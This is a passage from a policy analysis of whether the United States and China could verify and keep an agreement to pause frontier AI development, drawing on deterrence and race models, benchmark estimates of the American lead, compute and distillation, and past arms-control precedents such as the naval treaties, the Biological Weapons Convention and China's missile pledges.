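Gan also finds that deterrence becomes harder as a pause goes on. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. That is twice its six-month lag because much of its progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so a secret project that began later would move faster. After one year the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. Monitors would have to find cheating sooner, at greater cost, and after about 19 months the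 agreement would no longer be worth that cost to either country. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that limit to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost would make the agreement unworkable from the first day. If the leader needed two months to restart its work, the limit would fall to about 11 months.

The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time behind these dates come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, so the dates are not forecasts. The mechanism is more useful, because it shows that the American lead could look unchanged while the time to react was shrinking. An agreement that also limited new compute would slow this down, and so would very fast detection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that if verification worked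 almost in real time, a cheater might have only hours to gain a decisive advantage.

The same model partly supports McGuire's plan to widen the lead before negotiating. A follower that had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Export controls could therefore make an agreement easier to police, but they could also make China less willing to keep it. If the leader expected to win 55% of the control in a race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last about 11 months instead of 19. That fits Salib's view that China will not accept permanent second place.

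Pressure might also make China less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, riskier development. The opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind helped drive the unsafe choices. Participants' attitudes to risk alone could not explain these choices. The participants were not officials. Each participant's unsafe choices added only to their own risk, so the experiment did not test how people behave when an accident would harm both sides.

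### When inspection reveals too much

Gan accounts for the resources that monitoring uses but not for the information it might give away. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this loss of information the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state may arm secretly and another wants to prevent it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating unprofitable, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information, by attacking or building up its own forces, than keep the agreement. If inspectors need to see more than the monitored state can safely show them, no agreement is possible, even though both states would gain from one.

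States can sometimes avoid the problem by using their own satellites and spies to check compliance. When they need inspections, whether they can agree depends on what else the inspectors would learn. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, some agreement would always be possible, no matter how tempting cheating was or how slowly the other side could respond. With perfect monitoring, the other side would see the cheating begin and would be no worse off than without an agreement. So a strong Chinese temptation to cheat would not by itself rule out an agreement.

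Coe and Vaynman's cases include Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured other countries, which contributed to the 2003 war. A Chinese refusal to admit inspectors would be similarly ambiguous, since China might be hiding a violation or protecting unrelated secrets. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off between transparency and security in interwar and Cold War negotiations. They chose these cases for their variety, so the cases show that the trade-off can matter in very different settings but not how often it is decisive.

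By their criteria, a capability is hard to limit when it is small, spread over many sites, quick to produce or similar to civilian technology, or when inspecting it could expose other secrets nearby. AI is a mixed case because the largest data centers are few and conspicuous, but a forbidden training run may look much like commercial work, and the same servers can hold a company's most valuable models. The United States would also have to open its own sites to inspection, and because it is ahead, it might have more to lose. If researchers could design checks that revealed compliance and little else, those checks would reduce both the fear of cheating and the fear of losing technology.

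### Signals an exploiter would not send

A government can also become more trusted by showing what it wants. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that this is possible when trustworthy states are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. A rival can then learn from a gesture risky enough that a trustworthy state would make it but a state planning to exploit the rival usually would not. The rival learns nothing from a gesture that carries little risk, because both kinds of state would make it.

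Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50% chance that China would honor an agreement. China then does something that a trustworthy government would do 80% of the time and an exploiter 20% of the time. The official should now put the chance at 80%. In the signing decision with d = 0.5, that increase would be enough for the official to sign rather than refuse. If an exploiter were just as likely as a trustworthy government to do the same thing, the estimate should stay at 50%.

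China's agreement to hold talks in September 2026 is weak evidence by this standard, since a government that wanted American technology would also have agreed. A prompt warning through the incident channel about an embarrassing accident at a Chinese company would be stronger evidence. Admitting monitors to a large data center would be stronger still, because a government with a secret training run would have much more to lose by doing so. Kydd's reasoning also shows that Dulles was not necessarily unreasonable about the Soviet troop cuts of 1956, since a hostile government that was short of money might have made them too. People who apply the inherent bad faith model go wrong when they dismiss even the concessions that a hostile government would be unlikely to make.

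A signal large enough to persuade a rival may also be too dangerous to send. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, describe an intractable debate about how often this happens. Some scholars think that states have to assume the worst about each other, while others think that two well-meaning states can always find a signal risky enough to be believed but safe enough to send. If the United States paused first, as Lifland proposes, it would send a strong signal, because a government that only wanted to preserve its lead would not pause. In Gan's example, the leader could stop for almost 12 months before the follower overtook it. On those numbers, the United States could pause briefly and stay ahead, though its lead would shrink if China did not respond.

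### Whether information makes a race safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when rivals have no agreement. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

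A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, and with μ and e both 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity removes the risk. With five fully hostile teams, the risk is 80%.

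If the two hostile teams can see each other's capability, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, because teams that are nearly level cut back on safety to get ahead. This looks like a problem for agreements that depend on transparency. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies the question with a more general model. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explains that rivals who discover they are far apart in capability may compete less. It finds public knowledge of capabilities more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small advantage is very likely to decide the race.

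*Racing to the Precipice* does not show whether China would keep an agreement, because its teams cannot sign anything, inspect each other or punish cheating, and each makes only one choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the risk from getting ahead of safety research is low, the firms race. If it is high, keeping pace with safety research is stable and racing at full speed is not. In between, both are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

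Restraint is harder to sustain when rivals learn about a new model only after its release, because a cheater can build a larger lead before anyone responds. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint may survive only if the delay is short. But in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster detection can backfire, because each firm becomes more tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. In one example, disaster is very likely and each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. An arrangement to stop together then fails if detection becomes moderately faster, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only if detection becomes much faster. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore need to specify when each side stops, as well as what each side can inspect.

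### How well the assumptions fit real governments

All these models depend on how much a lead is worth. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the first team to finish wins everything. Gan treats a breakout as successful once the follower passes the paused leader. But Gan notes that in the main example, the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to reach AI better than human experts in every scientific field. The breakout would matter only if China could use its temporary lead, perhaps for a crippling cyberattack. Bauschard demands to know which capability China would lead in and for how long, and the answer is one of the most important inputs to the models.

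The risk of a shared disaster can also make an agreement harder to enforce. The signing calculation assumed that the United States would resume racing if it caught China cheating. In Gan's most dangerous scenario, an open race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 2.3% under a 36-month mutual pause. At first, the leading country would rather keep pausing than respond to a breakout by racing, so its threat to race is not credible, and even perfect monitoring would not deter China. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made a race less deadly. Until then, Washington might need another way to punish cheating, such as sanctions.

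Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing country is not very capable, the trailing country does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. If either condition applies to China, a secret Chinese project would be most dangerous late in the race, when China drew level with the United States.

Finally, the models treat each country as a single player with stable aims. China's leaders could sign sincerely while a company or a military unit trained a forbidden model without telling them. Beijing, in turn, has to consider that the next US president could abandon whatever this one signs. But Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as New Books Network summarizes it, argues that the uncertainty created by a change of leader or by social unrest can also make arms control possible between adversaries.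 An estimate of q made under one pair of leaders may therefore be badly out of date under the next.

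## Measuring the American lead and the cost of slowing down

Gan's dates depend on forecasters' judgment that China lags by six months, but researchers can also measure the lag by giving American and Chinese models the same tests. In late 2026 their results ranged from about three to seven months, depending largely on which abilities they tested. The cost of slowing down is harder to estimate because it also depends on how much of China's progress comes from American models, chips and data centers.

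### Turning test scores into months

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, and it produces a score rather than a date. One way to convert a gap in scores into months is to divide it by the speed at which the best score is rising. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and in September 2026 Epoch reported that the best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that speed, a gap of 7 points is half a year of progress:

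7 points ÷ 14 points a year = 0.5 years, or six months

Researchers can also measure the lead by finding when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score and counting forward from that date. The result may differ considerably from an estimate that converts the gap in points into months using a yearly rate of progress. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months. At 14 points a year, however, 8 points would be almost seven months. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was 7 points and three months.

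Part of the reason is probably that the best score rises in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. Kimi's lag was therefore five months measured from Gemini 3 Pro, which scored slightly higher, or more than eight months measured from GPT-5, which scored slightly lower. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148, below GPT-5's score, to 159, slightly above the central score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same week.

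Although Epoch's averages compare open-weight models with closed ones, they are a fair guide to how far China lags the United States. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly lower than the open-weight Kimi K2.6.

The measured gap depends at least as much on the choice of tests as on the arithmetic. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, sometimes by accident, and can advertise the tests on which they do well. Old tests also stop distinguishing between good models once they all get nearly everything right. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, dealt with this by scoring each generation of models against the best of its own time.

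### What government testers found

The American government tests Chinese models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known as CAISI. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. To get there, the agency used a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

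p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by fitting them to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek V4 solved tasks of some kind half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve them about 93% of the time.

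On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. V4 came close to GPT-5.5 on one set of mathematics problems, scoring 97% to GPT-5.5's 100%. But on an unpublished test of rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. An American agency, CAISI, picked the tests, which could raise suspicions of bias, but it committed to them before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science benchmark, so a botched setup is unlikely to explain the difference.

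McGuire also put the gap at eight months that spring, which was a reasonable reading of the best evidence at the time. But according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June performed about as well overall as an American model from the previous December. In hacking, it matched one from February, four months earlier.

Then, on July 16, Moonshot released Kimi K3. It beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models at coding the visible parts of websites and apps, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, British and American government testers reported that it trailed the best American models at hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the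 best American models averaged 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

Both results can be right. In July, American officials had good reason to be alarmed about market share in software tools, but could take some comfort about Chinese cyberattacks.

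### The lead in December 2026

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and proprietary models on December 3. He used an index that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, designed for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched or beaten its score. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, and an earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

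When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the lag was only 64 days. Twenty-nine days later it was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. A lag measured this way grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out, then drops suddenly, so a politician could cite a large gap or a small one by choosing the week.

Other measures give longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. Closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, and task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so open models were about 4.4 months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's data and found a larger gap in hacking, even for the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

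| Date | Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| Average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, overall | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open models, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Second half of 2026 | Barry | Open-weight models, hacking | 6–7 months |
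| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | 3 months |

The tests differ from row to row, so the table does not prove that the lead shrank from eight months to three during the year. Estimates from a single institution are better evidence of a trend. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated the gap for open models at six to ten months at the start of 2025 and later at four to seven months, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

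China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. A small percentage can still represent months of work. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8% below Claude Fable 5.2, a gap equivalent to three months.

All these dates come from models that companies have shown to outsiders. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the real lead is longer than the lead in the table.

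### The gap in computing power

McGuire estimated in May that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. Epoch's figures give China about one-seventh as much AI compute as the United States, but they cover what each country has received over several years, including foreign chips, while McGuire counted only what China makes in a single year. Both could be right, in which case most of China's AI compute probably came from abroad.

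A large advantage in compute does not necessarily produce a long lead. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it calls speculative, is about 11 times as high. GPT-5 came out less than six months before Kimi K2.5, which scored only 1.8 points lower. Copying from American models may partly explain why the gap was so small, as may the better training methods that developers find every few months.

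A partial test of McGuire's prediction that tighter export controls could widen the lead to 18 or 24 months began on November 19, 2026, when a Commerce Department rule took effect. The rule requires licenses for large amounts of computing on advanced American chips in data centers outside China. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all such access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter.

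Suppose that happened to every Chinese developer, that each release still brought the usual improvement, and that American companies kept their pace. China would then move at half speed, and the lead would grow by half a month every month. It would take 20 months to grow from eight months to 18, or two and a half years if it started from Raschka's three. McGuire's policy would also close other routes to American technology, so it might work faster. For now, the larger estimates of the lead are well below McGuire's. Ahmed (2026) describes a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

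### How much China depends on American technology

American chips reach Chinese developers by several routes, some of them legal, such as licensed sales of Nvidia's H200. McGuire also objects that Chinese factories use American chipmaking technology to produce their own chips.

Smuggling may matter more, but its scale is very uncertain. Epoch's median estimate puts the smuggled share of China's AI compute at about a third. Assuming the rest of China's compute is about the size this implies, the share would be less than a fifth under Epoch's low estimate of smuggled compute and more than half under its high estimate. Officials could cite the same study to argue that smuggling barely matters or that China depends on it.

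Developers who rent chips abroad don't have to import them. The Business Times mentions a New York Times report that a company ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia. In November, Asian data centers began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the hourly price of one advanced Nvidia chip fell by 7% in less than a month. The drop gives a rough idea of how much the Chinese demand was worth, though other things may have moved the price too.

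Distillation is the most disputed route. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. The researchers warned that developers who relied too much on the method would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

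Washington has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" extraction, and Beijing has replied that the United States wants a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, The Decoder reports. When American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, the regulators did not deny the practice. They called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official interviewed by Reuters.

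The two sides disagree mainly about how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. The same official said Washington considered it the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. The documents show that the practice is widespread, but not how much worse Chinese models would be without it. Distillation also cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

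Better evidence comes from what happens when Chinese companies find it harder to train on American models' answers. Z.ai planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that American companies' safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, which supports Washington's view. But in the same month Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models about three or four times the size. If Z.ai is right, good engineering can make up for at least some of what it used to gain from distillation.

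The belief that China depends heavily on distillation will look much stronger if American safeguards hold and Chinese models slip from three months behind American ones to a year behind. But the restrictions on overseas computing began at almost the same time as the safeguards, so it may be hard to tell which caused the slip. Separate results for companies with plenty of chips and companies without would help.

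### What a six-month pause would cost

How much lead the United States would lose by pausing alone depends on how much Chinese progress would stop along with American progress. Let s be the share of Chinese progress that depends on copying new American models. Then

lead after the pause = lead before − length of pause × (1 − s)

In this example, the United States starts with an eight-month lead and pauses for six months. If none of China's progress depends on new American models (s = 0), the lead falls to two months. If half of it does (s = 0.5), China makes only three months of progress during the pause, and the lead falls to five months. The shares in this table are illustrative because nobody has measured the real share. A negative number means China has moved ahead.

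| Share of Chinese progress that depends on new American models | Lead after the pause, starting from 8 months | Lead after the pause, starting from 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | −3 |
| 25% | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 0 |
| 75% | 6.5 | 1.5 |

The starting lead matters as much as the share of Chinese progress that depends on new American models. On CAISI's figure from May, a six-month pause would leave the United States ahead even if that share were zero. On Raschka's figure from December, the United States would stay ahead only if the share were more than half. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants a long pause without China, and it is why the September 2026 slowdown proposal tied the length of an American slowdown to the size of the lead.

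An American pause would also slow China by less than the full share of its progress that comes from copying. American models already on sale would remain available, and a Chinese developer eight months behind could still learn plenty from them. Safeguards against distillation could prevent that, with or without a pause. Tighter chip controls would also reduce the lead lost during a pause. If they halved the speed of Chinese progress, a six-month American pause would shrink the lead by three months, even if China copied nothing.

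A mutual slowdown, by contrast, would preserve the lead. If both countries stopped for six months and then resumed at their old speeds, an eight-month lead would still be eight months. If both worked at half speed for a year, each would make six months' worth of progress and the gap would stay the same. At that speed, China would need 16 months instead of eight to reach the current American level. Both countries would give up six months of model improvement, or about 7 points on Epoch's index, along with whatever the better models would have done for medicine, business or defense.

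So the fear of losing the lead applies mainly to a slowdown that only the United States observes, or to a cap that lets China catch up. If both countries agreed to stop for six months and China kept working in secret, the United States would be stopping alone. Its loss would still be limited by how soon it found out. If it discovered the cheating after two months and could restart at once, it would lose at most two months of its lead, provided that China could not speed up in the meantime.

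### What a lead is worth

McGuire writes that AI models are "doubling in capability every four months". At that rate, a model three months ahead is about 1.7 times as capable, one eight months ahead is four times as capable, and one two years ahead is 64 times as capable. This explains why he values a longer lead so highly. But the military value of a lead depends on what is doubling, since a model that can finish a task twice as long is not necessarily twice as useful to an army.

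The best argument that a short lead could be decisive is that AI may speed up its own development. If AI systems did most of the research and progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old speed. The leading country might then find a way to disable its rival's weapons or networks before the rival could respond. The results for Kimi K3 make a modest version of this plausible in hacking, because the leading models could fully exploit about half of the flaws in the test, while Kimi K3 could not fully exploit any. However, the simulated company network had no defenders, and real targets would try to repair the damage.

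Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, draws nearly the opposite lesson from history. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gained most from past industrial revolutions by spreading general-purpose technologies widely through their economies. Inventing those technologies first or dominating a new industry mattered less. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late 19th century, for instance, but the United States pulled ahead economically because it had many more engineers and firms able to use new machinery. Ding thinks the number of people with ordinary engineering skills matters more than the number of geniuses.

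If the same is true of AI, a short pause in training frontier models would do rather little harm to the United States. American hospitals, factories and banks could spend those six months putting existing models to use. The more important competition would be over adoption, where cheap Chinese models may have an advantage. DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of the seven benchmarks for which CAISI compared costs, and Reuters found that Beijing was promoting distilled models as a cheap way to bring AI into manufacturing. Bauschard imagines the United States owning the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Ding's argument doesn't necessarily favor China, however, because he found in earlier work that China was considerably worse at spreading new technologies than at producing them.

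Much of this dispute is measurable. Economists can count the firms that use AI and check whether their output per worker rises. Testers can check whether a gap of a few months in general ability is also a gap in hacking or drone control, and how quickly defenders can offset it. AI companies can measure how much AI speeds up their research. If the speedup stayed small for years, the case that a short lead could be decisive would weaken. If it reached tenfold, Ding's examples would be a poor guide, because the technology did not do the inventing in any of them.

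The belief that there is a point beyond which no rival could recover is a strategic assumption, because no country has reached such a point with AI. Nobody can say from experience how long a lead it would take, or whether allies, factories and nuclear weapons would still protect the loser. Someone who thinks that point is close may refuse to give up even one month of lead. Better statistics on adoption are unlikely to change that person's mind, but evidence that AI research is slowing might.

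## The record of past agreements, and how China handles AI risk at home

China has never signed a limit on AI development, so anyone who predicts that it would cheat on one has to argue from other agreements. Two precedents in the American debate did not involve China, so they show ways a treaty can fail but are not evidence of how Beijing would behave. The Chinese cases are more relevant but much less clear-cut. Beijing seems to have complied with an agreement on commercial hacking for a few years and then stopped. Washington rewarded China more than once for nearly the same promise about missiles. Scientists also found a banned gas coming from eastern China, probably from factories making insulating foam.

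### The naval treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention

The R Street Institute's first cautionary example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped battleship tonnage for the five largest navies. Japan accepted three tons for every five that the United States or Britain could have. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later.

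Japan left openly and gave the two years' notice the treaty required, so navies that had planned around the limits had time to respond. The treaty also probably did not hold the United States back. For much of the period, Congress would not pay for all the ships the naval treaties allowed. When Congress funded an all-out program in 1940, American shipyards outbuilt Japan's by a wide margin.

The comparison with AI is weakest on timing. A battleship took years to build, so a navy that began late stayed behind for years, whereas a company with its chips already installed could restart training in weeks or months. But nobody could count on two years' notice of a Chinese exit. If the American lead is three to seven months, as the tests of late 2026 suggest, the United States could lose it while rehiring research teams it had let go. The naval precedent is a good reason to keep teams and data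 centers ready during a pause, but a weak reason to refuse a pause.

The other precedent, the Biological Weapons Convention, is better evidence for the fear of undetected cheating. The Soviet Union became a party to it in 1975 and secretly built one of the largest germ-weapons programs in history. The United States first reported the breach to Congress in January 1984, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed the program's existence in April 1992, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). Because the American accusation came eight years before Yeltsin's confirmation, R Street overstates the case when it writes that the countries that complied "never saw the defection coming". But the United States had no way to settle the matter, because the convention has no inspectors. Its members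 have exchanged data on their own activities since 1987, but Russia has consistently reported "nothing new to declare" even though, by the American assessment, it absorbed the Soviet program and continued it.

A germ-weapons laboratory can be small and pass for a vaccine plant, but the largest AI data centers are hard to hide. The Soviet case more closely resembles small AI projects, such as adapting an open-weight model to help design a pathogen, which a few people could do on a few machines.

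The Soviet case understates the danger in one respect. President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, partly because his advisers thought they had little military value. The United States therefore gave up little it wanted by complying. A limit on frontier AI would stop American companies from doing something they very much want to do, so a secret Chinese breach could hurt the United States more.

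### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

On September 25, 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly help anyone else to do so, for economic advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, so Chinese hackers could still steal fighter jet plans for the Chinese air force, but not a company's designs for the benefit of its Chinese competitors. Neither side got inspectors, so American intelligence agencies and the security companies that victims hire had to do the checking.

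One of those companies published the best public measurement. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) tracked 72 hacker groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or in Chinese interests. It counted 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them on the networks of American organizations. The legal affairs site Lawfare read the study's chart as showing 60 to 70 active break-ins a month in 2014 and fewer than ten from the autumn of 2015. (The monthly figures add up to far more than 262 because one break-in can stay active for many months.) Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90% in two years and reported that security executives and government advisers thought Beijing appeared to be keeping its pledge.

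But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye offered several other explanations. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking, the first such charges against any foreign government's personnel. In April 2015 Obama authorized sanctions on hackers, and that summer newspapers reported that his officials were preparing to use them against Chinese companies. Meanwhile Xi was centralizing the military's hacking units, and his anti-corruption campaign threatened officers who used state resources for themselves. FireEye concluded that the agreement was only one event among several. It also noticed a further drop in hacking just before Xi visited Washington, and Beijing may have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment.

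FireEye's data cover only what it could see through its own customers and equipment. Victims also often find a break-in long after it starts, so the chart may undercount break-ins in its last months. Thirteen of the groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe or Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In the spring of 2016, for instance, three groups entered the networks of four companies that make semiconductors or the chemicals for them, though FireEye saw no data leave.

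Even a confirmed theft broke the promise only if it was done for a banned purpose, and nobody can determine the purpose from the victim's computers. For example, one group collected files on navigation software from an American technology company, and such software is useful to both a navy and a commercial competitor. An AI agreement that banned some purposes and allowed others would have the same problem.

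American officials later decided that China had resumed the hacking it had agreed to stop. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that Chinese hacking was well outside the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with a hacking campaign that had reached more than 45 technology companies, and said they worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the charges. By then the Trump administration had started a trade war, so China may have seen less to lose from American anger than it had in 2015. Or it may have meant to keep the promise only while the threat of sanctions lasted. On either account, China's restraint followed American pressure. That gives some support to McGuire and Salib, who both want pressure to come before an AI agreement, and rather less to the hope that China would keep an agreement once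 the pressure eased.

### Missiles for Pakistan

In 1991 and 1992 China promised to abide by the Missile Technology Control Regime, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). The regime is a voluntary understanding among supplier countries to restrict exports of missiles and their parts. The U.S. Department of State notes that it has no provisions for verification. The United States used spies and satellites to check whether China was complying, and American officials had to decide whether to make an accusation in public.

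In late 1992 China sent Pakistan a shipment connected with the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile. American analysts then argued for months over whether the crates held complete missiles, and whether China had modified the design to stay within the rules, according to the Wisconsin Project's *China’s Missile Sales to Islamabad Worry Washington*. In August 1993 the Clinton administration concluded that China had shipped M-11 equipment and technology, though not necessarily whole missiles. It barred ten Chinese firms and Pakistan's defense ministry from buying American missile technology for two years.

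Washington lifted the sanctions before the two years were up, after China pledged again in October 1994 to stop the sales. The new pledge closed a loophole. The regime's strictest rules applied to missiles that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. Any missile flies farther with a lighter load, so a seller could quote a range just under the limit by assuming a heavier one. In 1994 China agreed to judge missiles by how far they could fly with a 500-kilogram load, which meant the rules covered the M-11.

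Six years later, in November 2000, the Clinton administration agreed to waive missile sanctions and resume licensing satellite exports to China in return for another promise on missiles. By October 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the Bush administration had sanctioned 30 Chinese "entities" on 17 occasions for transfers to Pakistan, Iran and others, some of which concerned chemical weapons. The disputes have continued. Dawn's *US imposes sanctions on suppliers to Pakistan’s ballistic missile programme* reported that in 2023 and 2024 the State Department sanctioned Chinese suppliers to Pakistan's missile program, including a Beijing research institute that the department accused of helping to obtain equipment for testing rocket motors.

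Of all the Chinese cases, this one comes closest to what the Force Distance Times paper predicted for AI, that Beijing would break its promises and collect new rewards for renewing them. It is a strong argument against rewarding a promise before it is kept, though the case does not match the prediction exactly. The recent disputes concern equipment rather than missiles, which could mean that the pledges gradually reduced the trade, or only that Pakistan had learned to build missiles and no longer needed to buy them. The Congressional Research Service also specified that the sanctions were on entities, "not the government". That distinction may be real for a private company exporting machine tools, but it is much harder to believe that Chinese arms exporters sold ballistic missile technology to an ally in 1992 without anyone senior in Beijing knowing.

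### The banned gas from eastern China

CFC-11 is a gas that factories once used to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone, and the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required every country to stop producing it for such uses by 2010. Governments report their production, but air-monitoring stations also measure how much of the gas is in the atmosphere, which can reveal production that governments haven't reported.

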